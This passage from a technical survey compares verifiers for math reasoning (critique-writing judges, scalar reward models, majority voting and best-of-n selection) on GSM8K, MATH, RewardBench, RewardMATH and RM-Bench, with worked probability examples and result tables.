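| 100% for 7 in 10 candidates, 0% for the rest | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 90% for 6 in 10 candidates, 40% for the rest | 70.0% | 72.4% | 72.2% | 65.1% |

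In three of these cases, a single critique is right 70% of the time on average, but voting can raise that accuracy to nearly 100%, leave it unchanged or lower it. The result depends on whether most of the critiques miss the same kind of error. If a verifier always overlooks the word "each", its 32nd critique will overlook it too. Some overlap in what the critiques miss is likely, since one model writes them all after reading the same text.

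In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of wrong answers on 500 MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If the judges' mistakes were independent, that share would be only 14%, even if each judge accepted half of all wrong answers. So different models share blind spots, and critiques from the same model probably share them at least as often.

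Iyengar also derives when repeated checks make the accepted solutions less reliable. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that pass one check, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares that pass a majority of k checks. The share of accepted candidates that are correct falls when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

For example, suppose voting raises the acceptance rate from 80% to 90% for correct candidates and from 20% to 25% for wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the share of accepted candidates that are correct falls from 80% to 78.3%. The judges Iyengar studied met this condition on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

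In best-of-n, averaging scores, as Zhang and colleagues do, should be safer than majority voting. A wrong solution that 60% of critiques accept would pass a majority vote, but its average score of about 0.6 still loses to a correct solution at 0.9. More critiques make this ranking more reliable, even though most of them wrongly accept the wrong solution. A blind spot does the most damage when nearly every critique accepts the wrong solution, because its score is then close to 1. On GSM8K, averaging just two critiques did better than using the verifier's single most likely critique for all three Gemma model sizes.

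Results on harder problems are mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests verifiers on each step of solutions to olympiad-level problems. Voting over parallel critiques from the open model gpt-oss-20b had little effect, but letting the model write longer critiques raised its score from 59.69 to 70.93 out of 100. The paper suggests that steps need checking one after another, so voting over several short critiques can't replace a longer, more careful one.

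But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a clear gain from voting on the same benchmark, using the larger gpt-oss-120b to judge whole solutions. With false alarms held to at most 5%, one judgment caught 54.4% of wrong solutions and a vote over 16 caught 69.2%. Some of this gain may come from being able to choose how many of the 16 verdicts must be rejections before a solution is rejected, since the false alarm rate of a single yes-or-no verdict is fixed.

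*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) found that majority voting can make a model's judgments much less accurate. Models judged solutions to simple linear equations, including solutions that took valid but unusual routes, such as doubling both sides first. On a test set of these unusual solutions, both correct and flawed, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly 76.30% of the time with one response but only 32.04% with a majority vote of seven. Mazdarani and Toxtli suggest that voting can amplify a model's systematic preference for familiar solutions.

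That can explain only a small part of the drop. If single responses are right 76% of the time on average, a majority vote over seven independent responses can't be right less than about 70% of the time, however the mistakes are distributed. The two conditions also differed in decoding. The single responses used deterministic decoding, which always takes the most likely token, while the seven used random sampling.

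When a false pass is much worse than a false alarm, a verifier can use a stricter rule than averaging and accept a solution only if every critique accepts it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for olympiad proofs that requires five passes out of five. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that extra runs under this rule can only add rejections, so false passes fall and false alarms rise. If a single critique accepts 30% of wrong solutions and 90% of correct ones, five independent critiques all accept only 0.2% of the wrong solutions and 59% of the correct ones. If the critiques tended to miss the same errors, false passes would fall much less.

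## Picking the best of many solutions on GSM8K and MATH

Requiring five acceptances out of five rejects 41% of the correct solutions in that example. This is usually acceptable in selection, because losing one correct candidate does little harm if another survives. The share of surviving candidates that are correct is what matters.

Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p. The verifier accepts correct solutions at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the false-pass rate. A share pt of all candidates is then correct and passes, while a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. If we pick at random among the candidates that pass, the chance of a correct pick is

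pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then 300 of 1,000 candidates are correct and 270 of those pass. Of the 700 wrong ones, 140 pass, so a random pick from the 410 that pass is correct 66% of the time. If f falls to 0.05, only 35 wrong candidates pass and the figure rises to 89%.

Written as odds, the formula is simpler:

odds of a correct pick = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Cutting f to a quarter quadruples the odds that a pick is correct. Raising t can't help nearly as much, because it is already close to its maximum. With f at 0.2, even a verifier that accepted every correct solution would pick correctly only 68% of the time. The five-out-of-five rule makes sense for the same reason. If p = 0.3 and the critiques err independently, a pick that passes one critique is correct 56% of the time, and one that passes all five is correct 99% of the time. But only 18% of candidates pass all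 five, so the pool has to be larger.

How much a better verifier helps also depends on the problem. This table keeps t at 0.9:

| Share of candidates that are correct (p) | Correct picks with f = 0.2 | Correct picks with f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 30% | 66% | 89% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

The two verifiers perform almost the same on the easy problem. On the very hard one, both usually pick a wrong solution, and reaching 89% would require a false-pass rate of about 0.1%.

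Drawing new solutions until the verifier accepts one raises accuracy from p to the formula's result. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests an estimate of this gain on 144 pairings of twelve solvers with twelve verifiers. The solver made up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping at the first one the verifier accepted and keeping the last if it accepted none. The estimate predicted the measured gains, and was considerably more accurate with ten attempts than with three, as the formula would suggest. With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the verifier rejects all of the first three attempts about a third of the time, so accuracy is only 60% after three attempts. After ten it is 86%, close to the limit of 89%.

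### Why accuracy on single solutions can mislead

Researchers often report how many individual solutions a verifier classifies correctly. This is related to best-of-n accuracy, but a verifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90% of candidates correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. One verifier scores every candidate 0.9 on an easy problem and 0.1 on a hard one. With a cutoff of 0.5, 90% of its verdicts are right. But because it gives every candidate for a problem the same score, best-of-n does no better than a random pick, which is right 50% of the time. A second verifier scores every correct solution 0.4 and every wrong one 0.3. With the same cutoff, it rejects everything, so only half of its verdicts are right, but best-of-n picks a correct solution whenever the pool contains one.

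Two verifiers with the same average t and f can differ in how often they pick a correct solution, because the formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose p is 0.3 and t is 0.9 on every problem, and f averages 0.05. If f is 0.05 on every problem, picks are right 89% of the time. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong solution on one problem in twenty and none on the others, picks are right 28% of the time on that problem and always right elsewhere, which averages 96%. So false passes reduce accuracy less when they cluster on a few problems, though on those problems the verifier does no better than a random pick.

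For these reasons, best-of-n on a fixed pool is the better test of a selector, and Zhang and colleagues made it their main measure. They also reported classification accuracy. On MATH, their critique-first verifiers beat scalar scorers on both measures at all three Gemma sizes.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Their best-known results come from 9-billion-parameter Gemma verifiers trained only on GSM8K. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 candidate solutions for each GSM8K problem and 32 for each problem in MATH500, a standard 500-problem subset of MATH. The critique-first verifier averaged its scores from 32 critiques of each candidate. These models are all long out of date, so the results matter mainly as the first careful comparison of the two designs.

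The abstract of *Generative Verifiers* reports gains from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH. The lower figures are almost certainly Gemini's accuracy with one solution and no verifier, not the scalar scorer's. The abstract also reports a gain from 37.9% to 53.5% on abstract algebra, and the paper's results table lists that 37.9% as the accuracy with one solution and no verifier.

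The gap between the two verifiers is much smaller than these jumps. The paper shows the scalar scorer's GSM8K and MATH results only as curves, but the direct verifier, a close match for it, gives a fair idea of its accuracy on GSM8K. With 7-billion-parameter models, the direct verifier picked a correct solution for roughly 88% to 90% of the problems, and the critique-first verifier did so for 91.7% with a single critique per candidate. So the written critique probably added a few points on GSM8K, and a scalar scorer would have produced most of the 20-point improvement by itself.

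The clearest side-by-side figures are for four mathematics subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The verifiers, trained only on grade-school problems, again chose among 32 Gemini solutions.

| MMLU subject | One solution | Scalar scorer | Critique-first verifier | Gap between verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
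| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 1.3 points |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% | 3.1 points |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 points |

In the two school subjects, the scalar scorer achieved about 95% of the total improvement over using a single solution, compared with 64% in college mathematics and 78% in abstract algebra. The pattern fits the idea that a written check helps more on harder material, or on material further from the training problems. But the two harder tests have only 100 questions each, so their gaps amount to three or four questions.

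Zhang and colleagues tuned the scalar scorer with a large sweep over learning rates, weight decay and dropout, and kept the version that did best on validation problems, so a weak baseline does not obviously explain the gaps.

On MATH, the critique-first verifier needed 6.4 times fewer solutions to match the scalar scorer's best-of-32 result, or about five instead of 32. It did especially well in prealgebra, algebra and precalculus, and it led at all five difficulty levels. When each verifier's scores were used to weight a majority vote instead, the reduction shrank to 2.5-fold. Voting seems to make up for some of the scalar scorer's mistakes, as it did for Montgomery and colleagues.

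The 6.4-fold figure counts only the solutions. Judging five candidates with 32 critiques each requires 160 critiques, while the scalar scorer needs only 32 single passes, so a comparison at equal compute can give a quite different result.

### Newer comparisons on the same candidates

A separate group, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), compared many verifiers on one fixed pool of candidate solutions in *AgentV-RL*. Their own verifier writes a critique in several rounds and can run Python code to check a calculation. It checks each solution twice, once forward from the premises to the answer and once backward from the answer to the conditions in the problem. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, on 15,000 examples of such checks, then trained it on another 50,000 with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

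The main scalar scorer used for comparison was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used step scorer trained for mathematics. The table shows results with 128 candidates per problem. Gaokao 2023 consists of questions from Chinese university entrance exams.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH500 | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained critique-first, with Python (Qwen3-4B) | 93.3% | 79.0% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
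| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 92.2% | 72.4% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Trained critique-first, with Python (Llama3-8B) | 90.7% | 60.6% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted only | 83.9% | 51.0% | 41.3% | 33.3% |
| Scalar step scorer (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 95.4% | 70.2% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Scalar preference scorer (INF-ORM, 70B) | 91.5% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 40.0% |

The best critique-first verifier beat the step scorer by 8.8 points on MATH500, or 44 of the 500 problems. It also led on AIME, by two problems out of only 30. On GSM8K, the scalar scorer led by 2.1 points.

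Zhang, Fu and colleagues emphasize a lead of 25.2 points on MATH500 over the best previous outcome scorer. That scorer, like INF-ORM, is a general preference scorer, and such scorers helped little here. The five preference scorers reached only 47% to 55% on MATH500 with 128 candidates to choose from, and a separate revision test implies that the generator's first solutions were already right about 47% of the time. The 8.8-point lead over a scorer trained for mathematics is therefore more informative.

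Verifiers that write critiques did not always beat the step scorer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote critiques, scored 19 points lower than the step scorer on MATH500, although the two have about the same number of parameters. The Llama version of the trained verifier also scored lower than the step scorer on all four sets. The underlying model seems to matter at least as much as the design. Scalar step scorers varied just as widely. One got worse as the pool grew, falling from 36.0% on MATH500 with 32 candidates to 31.0% with 128.

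The comparison also changes several things at once, including the base model, the training data and access to Python. Access to Python doesn't fully explain the result, because a version without it still clearly beat the untrained model. Lee and colleagues separated two of the other differences, written critiques and step labels, in a four-way comparison. That comparison belongs with the evidence on locating wrong steps.

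### Verifiers that read several candidates together

All of these verifiers judge one candidate at a time. A verifier that reads the whole pool could compare solutions, find the line where they differ and work out which version is right. It also has access to how often each answer appears, so majority vote is an especially important baseline for it.

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a small model to choose among solutions using a method called GenSelect. The model receives the problem and a numbered list of candidate solutions, reasons about them in writing, and ends with the number of the one it judges best. For training, they took 37,000 math problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time and built lists of 2 to 16 of its solutions. In each list, at least one solution and at most half were correct. They then used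 reinforcement learning to reward the selector, also based on Qwen3-1.7B, for naming a correct solution.

They tested it on AIME and on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), another hard high-school contest, with eight candidates per problem:

| Generator and contest | One solution | Majority vote | Prompted 1.7B selector | Trained 1.7B selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
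| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 63.3% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 52.6% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 76.3% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 69.2% | 76.7% | 72.9% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 40.4% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 56.7% |

Without training, the selector barely improved on a single solution and usually lost to the vote by a wide margin. Training raised it above the vote every time, though on AIME the margin was only about two points, or roughly half a problem. On HMMT, the trained selector led by 11.3 points with the small generator and 6.3 with the larger one. With the larger generator, it almost matched a perfect selector, even though it had trained only on solutions from the smaller one. Gains on programming problems were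 smaller. Toshniwal and colleagues didn't include a scalar scorer, so their results show that training makes written selection work, but not that it beats scalar scoring.

A scalar scorer can also score candidates together. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) built one in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. It takes the generator's last-layer hidden states for the final-answer tokens of every candidate, and a single transformer layer shares information between the answers. The scorer also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. It averages its raw scores across candidates that give the same answer, then outputs one probability per candidate.

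Kim and colleagues trained this multi-sequence scorer on only 224 problems, with 64 solutions to each. On 134 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC 12), it picked a right answer from 64 candidates 58.7% of the time. The best scorer that read candidates one at a time, again Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, did so 55.2% of the time. When Kim and colleagues trained the same design on one candidate at a time, it predicted correctness no better than a much simpler scorer, so the improvement came from seeing the other candidates. The advantage was consistent only with pools of 16 or more candidates.

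Kim and colleagues found that majority vote was the weakest method on all five of their math sets. Weighting the vote by the step scorer's scores also gave worse results than taking its highest-scoring candidate. Montgomery and colleagues found the opposite. The generator may explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token limit. In one example, the only correct solution had the highest score, but weighted voting chose a different answer because no other candidate agreed with it.

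They also compared their scorer with GenSelect, using 16 candidates per problem. The scorer did better on all five sets, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. The largest gap was on AIME (46.2% against 35.6%), and the gap on MATH was 2.3 points. Judging a group took the scorer 0.006 seconds and GenSelect about 130 seconds.

However, GenSelect here was the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, prompted to select solutions but not trained to do so. A similar set-up from Toshniwal and colleagues scored 14 points below majority vote on both AIME exams before reinforcement learning. So the comparison shows that a trained scalar scorer beats a small untrained judge with a tiny fraction of the compute. A trained selector would be much harder to beat, and neither paper compares one with a trained scalar scorer.

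### How much GSM8K and MATH can still show

A verifier can add little accuracy when the generator is nearly always right. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that then solved 95% of MATH500 with one answer per problem. Even a perfect verifier could add at most five percentage points by correcting the remaining 25 problems, and a one-point difference between two verifiers would be only five problems. The strongest current models leave even less room for improvement.

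In 2024, weighting a majority vote by critique-first scores raised Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K result only from 93.4% to 93.5%, and they suggest that there was little left to gain. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trained a scalar scorer with only 2 million parameters, which reads the hidden states the generator computed while writing. The scorer nearly matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model about 3,500 times larger, at choosing among eight GSM8K solutions. Li and Zhu conclude that GSM8K is nearly saturated for this kind of test.

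A side experiment in the same paper shows that even a weak scorer can now do well on GSM8K. It measured how often a scorer ranks a correct candidate above a wrong one for the same problem. A small scorer that read only the text of the solutions ranked 52% of these pairs correctly, barely better than chance, but best-of-8 with this scorer was still right 82.2% of the time because most candidates were correct. The best hidden-state scorer ranked 72% of pairs correctly and reached 86.9%, so a 20-point improvement in ranking raised accuracy by only 4.7 points.

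A weaker generator brings back some of the room. The table compares Li and Zhu's scorer with a perfect selector, using eight candidates from each of two Llama models:

| Generator | Test set | Hidden-state scorer | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 48.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 30.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 56.8% | 87.1% |

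On MATH500, the scorer still falls 30 points short of a perfect choice with either generator, so the benchmark can separate verifiers well as long as the solutions come from a model of this level. The step scorer's 8.8-point deficit on MATH500 in *AgentV-RL* also came from a pool with many wrong solutions. But verifiers may rank differently on mistakes made by stronger models, which are the mistakes people now want to catch.

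Even when there is room to improve accuracy, the measured gain depends on the baseline. Bondarenko and colleagues also trained a lightweight scalar head to weight votes among solutions from a model that solved about 70% of MATH500. With two solutions per problem, the weighted vote reached 72.7% and the plain vote 70.0%, because a plain vote can't settle a disagreement between two solutions. With eight, the weighted vote led by only 0.7 points (78.2% to 77.5%), which is about the size of the variation between random draws.

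Another way to compare selectors more clearly on GSM8K is to leave out the problems on which they all get the same result, as Korman did. Korman's generator had only 0.6 billion parameters, but it solved 82% of GSM8K with one attempt and 94% within 32, so a perfect verifier could have added only 12 points on the full test set.

Current open models have more room to improve through selection on harder contests. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that selection raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT, more than verifiers that score candidates one at a time or in pairs. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, Li and Zhu found that the scorers they tested performed fairly similarly and all fell far short of a perfect selector. Many pools of candidates contained a correct solution that none of these scorers reliably found.

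Recent contests have few problems. On a 30-problem exam, each problem is worth 3.3 points, as much as most of the gaps between verifiers in this section. Kim and colleagues therefore avoided AIME 2024 and 2025 and drew 448 problems from the exams of 1983 to 2024. Older problems are more likely to have appeared in a generator's training data, but every verifier still chooses from the same solutions.

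## Paired tests of a correct solution against a subtly wrong one

Paired tests can separate verifiers even when the generator is nearly always right. Each item consists of a problem, one correct solution and one wrong solution, and the verifier passes if it gives the correct solution the higher score. Paired accuracy is the share of items it passes:

paired accuracy = share of pairs with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)

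Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right. Only the order of the two scores counts, so the test needs no cutoff and suits scalar scorers trained with either loss. Whoever builds the test chooses the wrong solutions, which can contain errors as small as one changed symbol. But the two solutions may also differ in other ways, and a verifier can pass by detecting any of those differences instead of the error.

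### RewardBench and the 2024 standings

The first widely used test of this kind was RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its reasoning section has 1,431 pairs about math and code, and other sections cover chat and safety.

Each of the 447 math pairs contains the reference solution to a MATH problem and a wrong solution from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. The 984 code pairs cover 164 tasks in each of six languages: C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Each code pair contains a working function and the same function with a bug, and the two often differ by only one or two tokens. The section score weights math and code equally.

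The table shows some of the 2024 results, with the code column averaged over the six languages. The prompted judges are general language models that reason about an answer in writing before they rate it. Prometheus is a language model trained specifically to do this.

| Verifier | Kind | Math pairs | Code pairs | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | Scalar scorer | 98.7% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
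| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 88.5% | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 72.5% | 97.3% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Prompted judge | 67.3% | 98.1% | 82.7% |
| Prometheus 8x7B | Trained judge | 69.7% | 85.1% | 77.4% |
| OpenAssistant Pythia (1.4B) | Scalar scorer | 95.1% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | Scalar scorer | 4.3% | 63.7% | 34.0% |

ArmoRM beat Prometheus by 20 points, and Lambert and colleagues concluded that the best open judges scored well below scalar scorers. This appears to contradict the idea that scalar scorers are worse at catching errors.

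But ArmoRM's lead over the GPT-4 models comes entirely from the math pairs. On code, where the correct and wrong solutions are almost identical, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were slightly ahead. It would also be strange if a 1.4-billion-parameter scorer could spot 95% of errors in competition math while GPT-4 Turbo spotted 67%, especially as the same scorer did only a little better than chance on code.

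### Recognizing the source instead of the error

In the math pairs, a person wrote every correct solution and a language model wrote every wrong one. Without checking any math, a scorer would therefore get 100% if it always rated human writing higher, or 0% if it always rated machine writing higher.

The lowest scores are the best evidence that this happened. A scorer that couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones should score near 50%, and with 447 pairs, chance alone would rarely move its score by more than five points. The DeBERTa scorer got 4.3%, and two others got 8.7% and 10.7%. Reversing the DeBERTa scorer's rankings would give 95.7%, so it distinguished correct from wrong solutions almost perfectly but consistently rated the wrong ones higher. Its ratings must have depended on something other than correctness.

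That something could be length or layout. *AceMath* (2024) notes that human-written solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that the correct solutions in these pairs consistently have fewer steps. The prompted judges may have lost points by preferring the longer, more detailed machine-written solutions, though this is only a guess.

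*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a replacement called RewardMATH, which has 483 problems, each with one correct solution and nine wrong ones from various models. GPT-4 rewrote the human solutions in the more detailed style of a language model, which removed most of the difference in length. A verifier passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones, so random guessing would pass 10% of problems.

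ArmoRM fell from 98.7% on the RewardBench math pairs to 20.5% on RewardMATH. RewardMATH's stricter rule explains only a small part of the drop. ArmoRM got 1.3% of its RewardBench comparisons wrong. At the same error rate on RewardMATH, with nine comparisons per problem, it would have failed at most 9 × 1.3% = 11.7% of the problems. It failed 79.5%, so it got at least 8.8% of the individual comparisons wrong, and probably many more.

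The rankings also changed. The small Pythia scorer dropped below a scorer that had been last on RewardBench. The best verifier Kim, Kang and colleagues tested was InternLM2-7B, a scalar preference scorer, with 37.3%. GPT-4o got 26.0%, now ahead of ArmoRM, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 15.3%. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most other prompted models scored close to zero because they gave all ten solutions the same rating. A tie counts as a failure, so these models scored low partly because their rating scale was coarse. Using the probability of "Yes" as the score, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids most ties.

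So removing the flaw erased ArmoRM's lead but didn't show that judges are better. Scalar scorers trained for mathematics did far better than either group. *AceMath* reports 68.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and 68.9% for its own 72-billion-parameter scorer. General math ability also matters for judges. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open models and found a correlation of 0.83 between their MATH and RewardMATH scores.

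RewardMATH doesn't completely remove the difference in source between correct and wrong solutions, because GPT-4 rewrote every correct one while a mix of models produced the wrong ones. A scorer that could recognize GPT-4's style would still have an advantage.

### Adding a critique to a scalar scorer

The verifiers in the standings differ in size, training data and much else. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison. Its verifier writes a critique of the response, and a scalar head then outputs a score based on the problem, the response and the critique. The baseline is an ordinary scalar scorer built from the same Llama 3 model and trained on the same pairs.

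To make the training pairs, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each prompt. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, chose the better response and wrote a critique of each. Training then had three stages:

1. The verifier learns to write critiques by imitating the large model's.
2. It writes its own critiques of all the training responses, and these replace the large model's.
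3. The scalar head trains on the new critiques, while the verifier continues to practice writing them.

The loss in the last stage is

L = −mean[log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻))] + λ L(critiques)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with the critique as an extra input, and L(critiques) is the ordinary language-model loss on the critique text. The researchers tuned learning rates for both designs and trained each model with two random seeds.

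Adding the critique raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.84 points with the 70-billion-parameter model. The average covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The critique version was significantly more accurate in every category at both sizes, but the paper shows the gain on reasoning alone only as bars in a chart.

The second training stage was essential. When the head was trained on the large model's critiques instead, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 points at 70B, which left the 8B verifier about one point below the plain scalar scorer. Presumably, a head trained only on excellent critiques learns to rely on them, and the critiques it gets at test time are weaker.

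Critique voting, which averaged the score over up to 16 critiques, raised reasoning accuracy by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model, and it didn't help in the other categories. When Ankner and colleagues sorted the reasoning pairs by the number of sentences in the responses, the 8B model's accuracy kept improving with more critiques only on responses of one or two sentences. On longer responses, it declined after eight critiques. This fits the earlier point that voting can't correct an error that most critiques miss.

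The gain is harder to interpret because the critique version learned from text written by a 405-billion-parameter model, and the baseline did not. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, avoided this problem with Critic-RM, which trains the verifier on a filtered set of its own critiques without extra supervision. They report gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted judges, so help from a larger critic probably doesn't fully explain the gain.

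Critiques can help or hurt a scorer, depending on which model writes them. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Llama scorer received critiques from a separate model. Without critiques, the scorer got 54.5% on RewardBench reasoning. Critiques from Mixtral-8x7B raised this to 66.8%, and critiques from the weaker Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43.1%.

The other difficulty is that a verifier can rank a pair correctly even when its critique is wrong. Ankner and colleagues published one reasoning pair, chosen at random. The problem asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, so x = 2/x − 1. This gives x² + x − 2 = 0, which has solutions 1 and −2, so the answer is −2. The wrong solution correctly reaches x² = 2 − x but uses −1 instead of 1 as the coefficient of x in the quadratic formula, gets 2 and −1, and answers −1.

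Substituting −1 into the original equation would expose the mistake, because the right-hand side comes to −3. Neither critique includes this check, although both recommend adding one to the solution. The 8B verifier's critique first calls 2 and −1 valid and then rejects 2. The 70B verifier's critique calls the final answer of −1 correct. It also calls the opening equation inaccurate, but offers the identical equation as a correction. Both verifiers still scored the correct solution higher, at 0.0027 versus −0.0149 for the 8B verifier and 0.0193 versus 0.0046 for the 70B verifier.

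The scalar head must have used something other than the critique's judgment of the answer. This pair comes from the RewardBench math set, so the head may have been recognizing the human-written reference.

### Do scalar scorers prefer polished wrong answers?

*RM-Bench* (2024) separates style from correctness by presenting answers at different levels of polish, from a short plain answer to a detailed one with formatting. In "normal" pairs, the correct and wrong answers have the same style. The correct answer is more polished in "easy" pairs, and the wrong answer is more polished in "hard" pairs. A scorer that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three types.

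*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the breakdown for nine earlier scalar scorers and its own. The figures cover chat and safety as well as math and code.

| Scalar scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 (27B) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron (70B) | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
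| Average of the nine earlier scorers | 84.5% | 74.2% | 52.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B, 40M pairs) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The earlier scorers rated a wrong answer above the correct one 26% of the time when the two matched in style and 48% of the time when the wrong answer was more polished. Four of the nine scorers rated the more polished wrong answer higher more than half the time. Correctness did affect the scores, but a difference in polish could cancel nearly all of that effect. *RM-Bench* reports that math and code were the hardest areas, where even average accuracy was barely better than chance.

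A test can hide a scorer's weakness when its correct and wrong solutions come from different sources. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) chose the Nemotron scorer to build its training data because, on GSM8K, it ranked a wrong model-written solution above the reference only 3.11% of the time. On RM-Bench, the same scorer ranked the wrong answer higher in 23.5% of normal pairs and 52.2% of hard ones. The RM-Bench questions are different and probably harder, but a low error rate against reference solutions doesn't guarantee a low error rate on other pairs.

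Writing a critique seems to help. The best critique-writing judge that Liu and colleagues list is RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained to judge. It averaged 83.9% over the three groups, so it still got about one comparison in six wrong. The best earlier scalar scorer, INF-ORM, averaged 75.4%. GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, averaged 73.1%, so its critiques gave no advantage over a good scalar scorer.

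The largest improvement came from a scalar scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2, which averaged 92.8% with 8 billion parameters and 96.0% in a version trained on more data. For the second version, a polished style raised the rate at which wrong answers won only from 3.1% to 6.5%. Scalar scorers can therefore largely overcome the preference for polish, so judging in a single pass doesn't make that preference unavoidable.

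### How Skywork-Reward-V2 improved

Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary scalar design and the Bradley-Terry loss, and focused on improving the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs with the help of search engines and language models, and for code they had a language model run the program. A group of language models then labeled similar pairs, using the human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. Each round concentrated on the kinds of pairs the current scorer got wrong. In the second stage, scorers trained on this data automatically filtered the millions of remaining pairs. The "40M" version also trains on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

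Human checking helped most. In a test of one round, it raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting scorer.

Skywork-Reward-V2 may show that a scalar scorer can learn from written judgments in training and then work without them at test time. It doesn't show that written judgments are useless, because its training labels come partly from language models that wrote out their judgments.

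Training data doesn't fully explain the scores either. The 8B Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 versions in the table trained on the same 26 million pairs, but their scores on hard comparisons differ by 16 points. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 54.8% on these comparisons, far below the 8B versions and only slightly above the older INF-ORM.

### Tests with checkable answers

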